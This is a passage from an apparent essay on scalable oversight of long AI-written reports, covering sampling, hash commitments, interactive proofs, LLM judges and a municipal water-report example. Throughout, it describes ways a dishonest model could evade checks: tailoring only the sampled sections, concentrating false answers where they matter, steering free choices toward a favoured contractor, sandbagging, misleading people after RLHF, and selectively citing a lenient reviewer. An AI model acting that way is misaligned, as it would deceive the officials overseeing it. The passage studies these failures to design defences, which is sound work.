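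These figures assume that the official recognizes every wrong section. At Gemma's 42% detection rate in the LIFT experiment, finding one wrong part where 1% are wrong would take 712 checks instead of 299. To allow for such failures, the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* require estimates, for each application, of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

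### Fixing the text before drawing the sample

Sampling works only if the writer cannot change the text after learning which sections the official will read. If the model hands over only its 110 claims and writes each section when the official asks for it, it can write ten excellent sections for ten requests and never write the other ninety. With a 60,000-word report, the official can prevent this by asking for the whole file first and keeping a copy. That is less practical when the detail consists of billions of recorded steps.

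A hash tree lets the model commit to a text without sending all of it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. The model hashes each of the 100 sections, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The official stores the root and only then asks for section 37. The model sends that section and up to seven other hashes, from which the official's computer recomputes the root. If the model has changed even a comma in section 37, the result will not match the stored root. With a million sections, the model would send 20 hashes.

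The root identifies the text but doesn't show whether it is true. A report with the wrong figure for road closures has just as valid a root as a correct one. In practice a root fits only one text, but the official can't learn anything about the text from it. An outline has almost the opposite weakness, since it describes the text but fits countless versions of it.

### A check at the top that reaches every detail

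An exact calculation can be checked from its result down to its input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) describe in *Delegating Computation* how a server can run a long calculation for a client and then prove that the result is right. They represent the calculation as a layered circuit, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The client checks a claim about the result by turning it into a claim about the next layer down, and repeats this until the claim is only about the input, which the client already has.

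This works because of a low-degree encoding, which spreads an error in one value over many positions. Suppose a layer holds the costs of work in four districts: 3, 5, 4 and 7 million dollars. Label the districts (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* + 2*y* + *xy*

gives each district's cost at its label, so *f*(1, 1) = 7. It is the only formula that does so without squares or higher powers of *x* or *y*, which is what makes it low-degree. The formula also has values at points that are not districts, such as *f*(10, 3) = 49, and those values generally depend on all four costs. To keep the numbers small, the server and client replace every result with its remainder after division by a prime such as 101. Then *x* and *y* each run from 0 to 100, which gives 10,201 points.

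If the server changes the last cost from 7 to 8, the formula becomes 3 + *x* + 2*y* + 2*xy*. The lists of costs differ in one place out of four, but the formulas differ wherever *x* and *y* are both nonzero. That covers 10,000 of the 10,201 points, so a check at one random point has about a 98% chance of exposing the change.

Now suppose the server claims that the four costs total 20, when they really total 19. The client could add up four numbers, but not the millions in a real layer. It runs a procedure called a sum-check instead:

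1. The client asks for the total of *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true answer is 8 + 3*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 11, which add up to 19. To support a total of 20, the server has to send something else, such as 8 + 4*x*.
2. The client picks a random *x*, say 10. The server's formula gives 48, while the true one gives 38.
3. The client asks for *f*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. Its values at 0 and 1 must now add up to 48. The true formula, 13 + 12*y*, gives 38, so the server has to send another false one, such as 13 + 22*y*.
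4. The client picks a random *y*, say 3. The server's formula gives 79, so the server has now claimed that *f*(10, 3) is 79, when it is 49.

A false claim about the total has become a false claim about the encoding of the layer below. The server goes undetected only if the client picks a point where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% over both rounds. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) sets this protocol as a task for AI agents and uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 (about 2.3 quintillion), so the chance is negligible.

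The client still can't check *f*(10, 3) without knowing all four costs. But each cost is the sum or product of two values one layer down, so *f*(10, 3) is a sum over that layer. Another sum-check turns it into a claim about that layer's encoding. Some gates multiply, so the formulas in the full protocol can contain squares, and the server sends three numbers for each formula. For a layer of about a million values, it sends 40 such formulas and one other message. At the bottom layer, the client evaluates the encoding of the input directly and checks whether the last claim is true.

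Much like a decomposition check, each step involves only two neighbouring layers, as *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) points out. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the client's work is proportional to the number of layers and the length of the input, and grows only logarithmically with the number of gates. The mathematics is well supported. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) verifies the central part of a soundness proof by machine and proves the rest on paper.

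### Why prose is different

In a circuit, an exact rule determines every value from the values below it. No such rule produces a chapter's claim from the claims of its ten sections, so a person has to judge whether the sections support it. If section 4.2 gives the wrong construction cost, that error may not change any other sentence in the report.

A computer could treat the letters of the report as numbers and encode those. Like a hash, the encoding would reveal any later change to the text, but it would not show that a figure was wrong from the start. The random points are also a problem, because no official can judge a mixture of ten parts of one section and three parts of another. The client in the example, by contrast, learns something from *f*(10, 3), even though it mixes four costs in strange proportions.

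The method could still check the exact parts of a report. If the $210 million comes from a spreadsheet with a million entries, the official could confirm the calculation without repeating it, but would still have to check whether the entries were right. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer method to calculations with rounding by tracking the numerical error at every step. The method still can't check a judgement about whether a pipe is worth repairing.

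### How to avoid debate

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study what a single untrusted prover can prove when the computation does include human judgements. (This Chen is not the one who trained models with checklists.) They treat those judgements as answers from an oracle, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did for debate.

The starting point is a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who showed that no efficient proof system of this kind works for every computation with every oracle. Suppose a computation sends an oracle 1,000 unrelated questions and its result depends on every answer. One false answer is enough to change the result, so the verifier has to check nearly every answer. In a debate, the opponent would point to the false answer, but a lone prover has no reason to.

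Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves to ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, suppose the city asks whether each of 1,000 stretches of pipe is corroded, and replaces them all if more than half are. If 700 are corroded, a dishonest model has to falsify 200 answers to reverse the decision. Any 199 false answers leave it unchanged, so ε is 0.199. Robustness resembles stability, but is measured in wrong answers rather than probabilities.

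The definition of robustness is stricter than it looks when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the model falsely records that the pipes are made of iron, then truthfully answers 500 follow-up questions about iron pipes. Only the first answer counts as wrong. A robust computation must give the right result despite that error, which rules out any computation whose result depends on the answer to one early question.

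The simplest of their protocols for robust computations takes five steps:

1. The verifier chooses the settings for the hash tree and the proof.
2. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
3. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list matching the root, and that the computation, when it uses those answers, asks those questions and produces the claimed result.
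4. The verifier picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals the question and answer at each, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.
5. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and every answer matches.

The proof in step 3 replaces all the decomposition checks and requires no human judgement. It can't establish that the answers are true, so step 4 carries out a sample of the content checks. Step 3 is still needed because, without it, a model could record true answers that favour repair and still output the conclusion that they favour replacement.

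If the announced result is wrong, robustness guarantees that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of these false answers is at most 1/*e*², or about 14%. When ε is 1%, this means 200 human judgements, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten billion. About 300 judgements would bring the chance below 5%, as in the sampling example.

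### Checksums for questions that depend on one another

The five-step protocol is only computationally sound, because a prover with enough computing power could find two lists with the same root. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. That version has to do without the hash tree.

In this version, the verifier reads a few positions in the list of questions and answers and rejects the list if it is far from every acceptable one. But the verifier has to get those positions from the prover, who may lie about which questions the computation asked. If no question depends on another's answer, the method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solves this problem, because the questions can then be worked out without human judgement.

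That method is not enough when each level of questions depends on answers in earlier levels. A check on the second level shows only that its questions follow from some list close to the true first-level list. There are many such lists, and the prover could choose a convenient one after seeing which positions the verifier wanted to read. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of every level at the start.

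For the four district costs, a checksum could be the total, 3 + 5 + 4 + 7 = 19, together with a weighted total, 1×3 + 2×5 + 3×4 + 4×7 = 53. Raising the second cost by 1 changes these to 20 and 55, while raising the third by 1 changes them to 20 and 56. Any two different lists that each differ from the original in at most one cost have different checksums, so once the prover has sent a checksum, at most one of these lists will match it.

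A checksum is a weaker commitment than a hash, because a list that differs in many places can have the same checksum. But even a prover with unlimited computing power can't find a second nearby list with the same checksum. A checksum is also much longer than a hash. The type Chen and colleagues use needs two numbers for every change it allows for, so allowing for 10,000 changes takes 20,000 numbers.

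The table shows roughly how many questions the verifier asks the oracle, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 2^(−σ).

| Setting | Holds against | Oracle questions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, independent questions | Any prover | σ/ε |
| Robust computation, questions in *d* levels | Any prover | σ*d*/ε |
| Robust computation, with a hash tree | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1/ε |
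| Oracle that follows a low-degree formula | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1 |

The last row doesn't require a robust computation. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree formula, an error in one recorded answer spreads to almost every point of the encoding, as it did with the district costs, so one random question exposes it. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be put into this form. But human judgement has no known formula, and nobody can say what an official would answer at a point that doesn't correspond to a real question.

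### Restoring a saved copy of the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bind the prover to its answers without a hash tree or checksums. If the verifier controls the machine that runs the model, it can save the model's state just after the model has worked out its answers. It asks for answer 12, restores the saved state, asks for answer 40, and so on. The restored state contains no record of earlier questions, so the model can't adapt one answer to another, and its replies amount to a fixed list. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as a file on another machine.

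The protocol works even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements no longer grows with the number of levels. One run checks (ln 6)/ε answers, or 180 when ε is 1%, and accepts a wrong result at most a third of the time. Three runs reduce that chance to below 4% and take 540 judgements. The computation has to be robust only on the input in question, while Chen and colleagues require it to be robust on every input.

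Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of neural network that judged handwritten digits in the 2018 debate experiment. They showed the network between 256 and about 67 million random six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on whether it was, for instance, a 5. However many views they used, the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 judgements to bring the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. The number barely changed because reversing the vote always meant falsifying about 31% of the answers, and the chance that 77 random checks all miss the false answers is less than one in two trillion.

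For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as simply running them. The test looked up the network's answers in a table, so this ratio should shrink when each judgement takes substantial computation.

A majority vote doesn't need a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, because the verifier could estimate the result directly from about 80 random views. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test did neither. The researchers also selected images with a reasonably clear vote, so the test doesn't show how often real tasks are robust.

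### Making a report robust

Chen and colleagues' opening example, the long contract in which every passage has to be right, comes from doubly-efficient debate. Their theorem does not help with this example if it is taken literally. If one bad passage among 10,000 changes the verdict, a single false answer can hide it, so the verifier has to check nearly everything. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust, but suggest that redundancy could make many of them so, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

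Redundancy of this kind helps surprisingly little when every section of a report matters. Suppose five people judge each of the water report's 100 sections, and the official approves the report only if a majority passes every section. A dishonest model can hide one bad section by falsifying three of the 500 judgements, so the result is reliable only with at most two false answers, and ε is 0.4%. The protocol then requires 2/0.004 = 500 random checks, as many as there are judgements. With 99 people per section, ε is still just under 0.5% and the protocol requires about 400 checks. Majority votes protect against randomly scattered mistakes, but a dishonest model will put all its false answers in one section.

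Limiting how much each part can change the result helps more. Suppose replacing the pipes looks $50 million cheaper than repairing them, based on separate estimates for 100 streets. Software could reject any estimate outside a $2 million range that engineers have set for that street. Each false estimate could then shift the total by at most $2 million, so 24 of them could not close the gap. With ε at 24%, the protocol needs only nine checks. However, engineers have to set 100 ranges in advance, and an honest estimate for a street with an old tunnel under it may fall outside its range.

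The official could also ask a looser question, such as whether at least 90% of a contract's passages are sound. If only 80% are, a dishonest model has to falsify a tenth of the answers to reach 90%, and about 20 checks would probably catch it. For a plain percentage like this, the official could also just sample the passages, as with the majority vote. Such a score could serve as a training reward, but not as grounds for signing a contract that a single bad clause can ruin.

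The theorems also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to a question and that an honest prover knows that answer. A real model has to predict what people will answer. An honest model whose predictions match people's answers 99% of the time would pass 200 checks in a row only 13% of the time. The official could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to distinguish occasional wrong predictions from lies. In their work on debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the similar question of what happens when the debaters have only an approximately correct copy of the oracle.

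Finally, random checks cover only the questions included in the computation. If no question mentions interest, for instance, random checks will not detect its omission from chapter 4. Chen and colleagues assume that the verifier has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the means to run it. They also leave open how to verify a task that nobody can fully describe as a computation.

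## Where a correct structure leaves the content unchecked

The official can do every decomposition check on the water report correctly, find nothing wrong, and still approve a report that harms the city. The induction from the sections up to the recommendation holds only under certain conditions, any of which can fail even when the outline is sound.

| Condition | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
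| Each claim is precise enough to test | Bad texts satisfy the claim too | "Tests whether relining works" is true of a trial on two pipes |
| The content check notices whatever decides the claim | One word or number changes everything | A section gives leakage per day, and the chapter treats it as leakage per year |
| Sections affect one another only through their claims | Each section is fine alone, but they can't all hold | Three chapters each need 12 of the city's 30 repair crews in the same summer |
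| The claims cover everything the text does | The harm lies in a passage that no claim mentions | A comparison of suppliers also commits the city to one of them for 20 years |
| The checker judges the content | The checker responds to appearance | A wrong cost passes because it has a footnote |

Unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, any of these faults would be plain to a competent reader who looked in the right place.

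### Good outlines and good writing

If a good outline ensured good text, the methods with the best outlines would also produce the best writing. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, compared outlines and finished texts from seven long-form writing methods. Four plan with an explicit outline. The other three are baselines without an outlining stage of their own, though Song scored outlines for them too. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did all the writing and grading.

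Song reports rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 between outline scores and the corresponding writing scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The table shows the paper's two sets of outline scores beside one of its two measures of writing quality. The ten-point scores are averages over three lengths of text.

| Method | Outline, 5-point scale | Outline, 10-point scale | Writing, 10-point scale |
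|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.80 | 6.61 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.97 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 6.70 | 6.19 |
| Baseline with self-revision | 3.03 | 6.60 | 6.06 |
| Baseline with step-by-step prompt | 2.95 | 6.30 | 6.17 |
| Baseline with a single prompt | 2.76 | 6.43 | 6.70 |

The single prompt produced the worst outlines on the five-point scale but the best writing. However, the two sets of outline scores disagree, with CogWriter's outlines second in one and last in the other. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between average outline scores and writing quality is −0.29 for the first set and 0.57 for the second, so we can't tell from this study how strong the relation is.

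It has other weaknesses, most of which Song acknowledges. The writing scores cover only six samples. The methods extracted outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones, and some ran without important components. Nothing controlled how faithfully the model turned an outline into prose. Even a correlation of 0.58 would be little help to the official, because it compares methods on average and the official has to judge a single report.

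### Claims that too many texts satisfy

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used far better graders. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for computing. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

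The two expert reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. Yet both reviewers found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents also completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing.

The main problem was the evidence. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, mostly artificial or picked by hand, and gave up on the hypotheses early. One agent had to find a way to detect changes in a model's incoming data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

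Suppose a supervisor had approved an outline with the line "tests whether signals inside the model reveal a change in the data". The agent's text satisfies that line, but so would a much better study, because the line sets no standard for how many signals to try or which data to use.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper found many of the faults the experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A report is more useful if the checker marks which faults would overturn the claim that the faulty part supports.

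These are only two cases. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures.

The agents in these cases seem to have done poor work in good faith. Loose claims are more dangerous if a model has learned to pursue some aim of its own. Suppose a section has to list 20 streets for the first year of work, out of 40 that are equally urgent. About 138 billion different selections would satisfy the claim "lists 20 of the most urgent streets". A model that favoured one contractor could always choose streets where that contractor already works. The official could investigate each street on the list and find that it belonged there.

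When an instruction or a training reward allows many solutions, a model can choose among them to serve another purpose, and the harm can build up over many decisions that each look reasonable. UK AISI's research agenda, citing Pfau and Irving (2025), calls this the exploitable search problem. Research advice is especially vulnerable because there is rarely one correct answer to compare the advice with.

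The official could remove the free choice by drawing 20 of the 40 streets by lot. But somebody must first list the acceptable options and establish that they are equally good, which is manageable for streets and very hard for the arguments in a chapter. Any restriction also has to apply to the decisions that matter, because restricting the wording doesn't help much. The agenda considers accepting only texts whose hash has a certain value, but a model could keep rephrasing the text until its preferred solution passed.

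Another approach would be to prove that a model does not use its free choices. UK AISI lists both approaches as open problems and warns that a model might deliberately perform below its ability so that its supervisors restrict it too little.

The best response to ordinary poor work is a tighter claim, such as "tests relining on at least 40 pipes drawn at random from every district, and reports every failure". Tighter claims are longer. If each claim grew from 60 words to 120, a checker would have to read 3,000 words instead of 1,800 to follow a single path through the report, and 86,400 instead of 73,200 to check it in full.

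Tighter claims also give the writer more ways to fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 requirements that software could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

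Planning before writing made no difference. Correcting a finished answer, or making up to five attempts, let the models handle only one or two more requirements. Banning a letter is an unusual requirement, and models may do better with requirements about substance. A missed requirement that software can detect mainly delays the official, because the section is sent back before anyone relies on it.

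### One word or one number

Suppose section 3.4 lists the loss from the old pipes as 3 million litres a day, and the chapter adds this to a column of yearly figures. That item is too low by a factor of 365, although both passages look normal. A single wrong "not" can do as much damage. If the state requires the city to dig up the old pipes, a sentence saying that it does not leaves out a $70 million cost. A judge that rates a 600-word section from 1 to 5 has little reason to rate the versions with and without the "not" differently.

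Definitions and units can go into a shared glossary, which the official approves once. Each content check then includes comparing the section with the glossary, so that a section on costs cannot leave out labour unnoticed. If the glossary has 40 entries of 25 words, including all of it in each of the 100 content checks would add 100,000 words of reading. Including only the five entries that each section uses would add 12,500, but someone has to select them correctly.

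A glossary with gaps can also make checking worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a similar aid, a record of which documents are still in force, using 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. An answer that cites an old standard may describe it accurately and still be wrong, only because the standard had already been replaced by the date in question.

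The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, without the sentences that announced the replacement. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record showed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
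|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it. They still did worse when the record contained only the true statement "no replacement recorded". Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although the gain for Claude was not statistically significant. Gemma regained at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. Judges that regained catches also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a later one had amended but not replaced.

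It may be safer to keep the two sources apart, with software looking up each term in the glossary and a judge reading the section without seeing the result. In this experiment, a plain lookup would have caught every fault whose entry survived, and Gemini caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts, so together they would have missed one. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still produce the false alarms that Gemini raised when it had only the texts.

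### Sections that conflict

A report with 100 sections has 4,950 pairs of sections, so at least one conflict is likely even if any given pair rarely conflicts. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict in the report would be 99%.

In Vasileva's experiment, each requirement was reasonable by itself, but larger sets were much more likely to contain a conflict. Before any task went to a model, software discarded sets of requirements that no text could satisfy together. It rejected about 32% of the sets of four and about 98% of the sets of twelve. A set of four contains 6 pairs and a set of twelve contains 66, so a 6% chance of conflict per pair would produce roughly both figures.

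The software had removed impossible sets of requirements, so the models' failures had another cause. Missing one requirement made a model only slightly more likely to miss another, so the failures were mostly independent. The official also needs to distinguish missed requirements from conflicting ones. If a section misses a requirement, the model can try again, but if two requirements conflict, rewriting won't help and someone has to change the outline.

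Comparing the pairs by their claims alone would cut the reading from 5.9 million words to 594,000, which a model could do for little money, but it would miss conflicts in details that the claims leave out. False alarms would also add to the official's reading. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs, the official would have to read about 50 pairs in full, or 59,400 words, nearly the length of the whole report.

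Comparing sections in pairs also misses conflicts that only appear among three or more. If three chapters each need 12 of the city's 30 crews in the same summer, any two need 24, but all three need 36. A document with 100 sections has 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can compare them all by reading.

An interface table handles this better. It has a row for each section, listing the quantities that section assumes or uses, such as the lifetime of a pipe, the interest rate, the year of the prices and the number of crews. Software can flag a pipe lifetime of fifty years in one chapter and eighty in another, and can add up the crews for each summer. The content check must then confirm that each row matches its section. At ten entries per section and about five words per entry, the table adds 5,000 words to a full check.

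Readers can use the table to find only conflicts that involve one of its columns, and someone has to choose the columns. Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts for the same purpose in software, where a tool can prove that the entries are compatible. For prose, the closest tested method is in VeriHarness. Zhang and colleagues searched for disagreements between ten versions of the same piece of work, so their results don't show how well a search would find contradictions within one report.

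### Clauses and side effects

Section 8.5 is presented as a comparison of three suppliers on price and reliability, and the comparison is accurate. The section passes its content check even though its last paragraph also commits the city to buy from one of the suppliers for 20 years.

One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left this kind of side effect when it saved an access token, which works much like a password, in the project's code repository. A reviewer who read only the finished paper could not have known about it. The researchers found the token by going through the agent's logs.

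To catch such things, a checker has to run the content check in reverse and list everything in the text that its claim leaves out. The report has about 30 sentences per section. If ten in each section did not directly serve its claim, the list for the whole report would have 1,000 entries, nearly all of them harmless background. A narrower list would cover only sentences that authorize spending, create a duty or give someone permission.

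Whoever makes the list may also miss things. The nearest tested method is Lin and colleagues' omission detector, and the doctors who reviewed it did not measure this risk.

Where possible, it is better to give unmentioned text no effect. A contract can state that no duty binds the city unless it appears in an approved schedule. An operating system can stop a program from opening files or contacting machines outside an approved list, whatever its code contains. However, legitimate details also lose their effect if they are left out. If the schedule omits a warranty that the city wanted, the supplier need not honour it, and a program may stop working because its list omits a file it needs.

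### Form mistaken for content

A model can learn to produce a tidy section with sources, tables and a confident tone even when the content doesn't deserve trust. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The researchers used programming problems and questions about the QuALITY stories because software could determine the right answers to both. People judged answers from the same model before and after training.

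The main comparison covered only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so better answers could not explain any rise in approval. The researchers concluded that training taught the model to convince people without a matching improvement in correctness, although nobody had instructed it to mislead them.

Model judges have similar weaknesses. To isolate the effect of citations, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, and paired each with a version that had the same substance plus source labels and other signs of evidence. The right verdict was therefore always a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the preference. Full citations and bare source labels had the strongest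 effects.

A simple remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations, and Zhao and colleagues tried this with increasingly strict instructions. In one set of pairs, GPT-5.5 had originally picked the weaker answer 50.5% of the time when that answer had citations, and strict instructions reduced this to zero. Judges still recognized plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy.

The instructions made the judging worse in less obvious cases. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under stricter instructions, the judges declared more ties. A judge that can't tell a complete argument from one with a missing step would be of little use to an official checking a chapter on costs.

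A two-step method worked much better. A model first rewrites both answers in the same plain form, keeping the conclusion, the steps and a note of anything unsupported. A second call then compares the results. This recovered 96.5% to 100% of the verdicts for the more complete answer, but it requires two calls per comparison. Zhao and colleagues present it as a baseline for audits and do not consider it ready for deployment.

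The rewriting step also needs checking, as any summary does. In a real report, the official also needs to know which figures have a source. The official could have a model judge the argument without its citations, and separately check whether each source supports its figure.

Adding more judges seems to help less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several language models with Jev, a cheaper model built for such decisions. The median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any test set. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong and every language model gave a verdict, the median of three language models was the same wrong answer. A few of those cases may reflect mistakes in the reference labels.

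Using several judges can make a check worse if the writer decides whose verdict counts. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could consult three outside AI reviewers as well as their own. The most lenient outside reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far more critical. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The official should choose the judges and decide how to combine their verdicts before the writer sees any verdicts.
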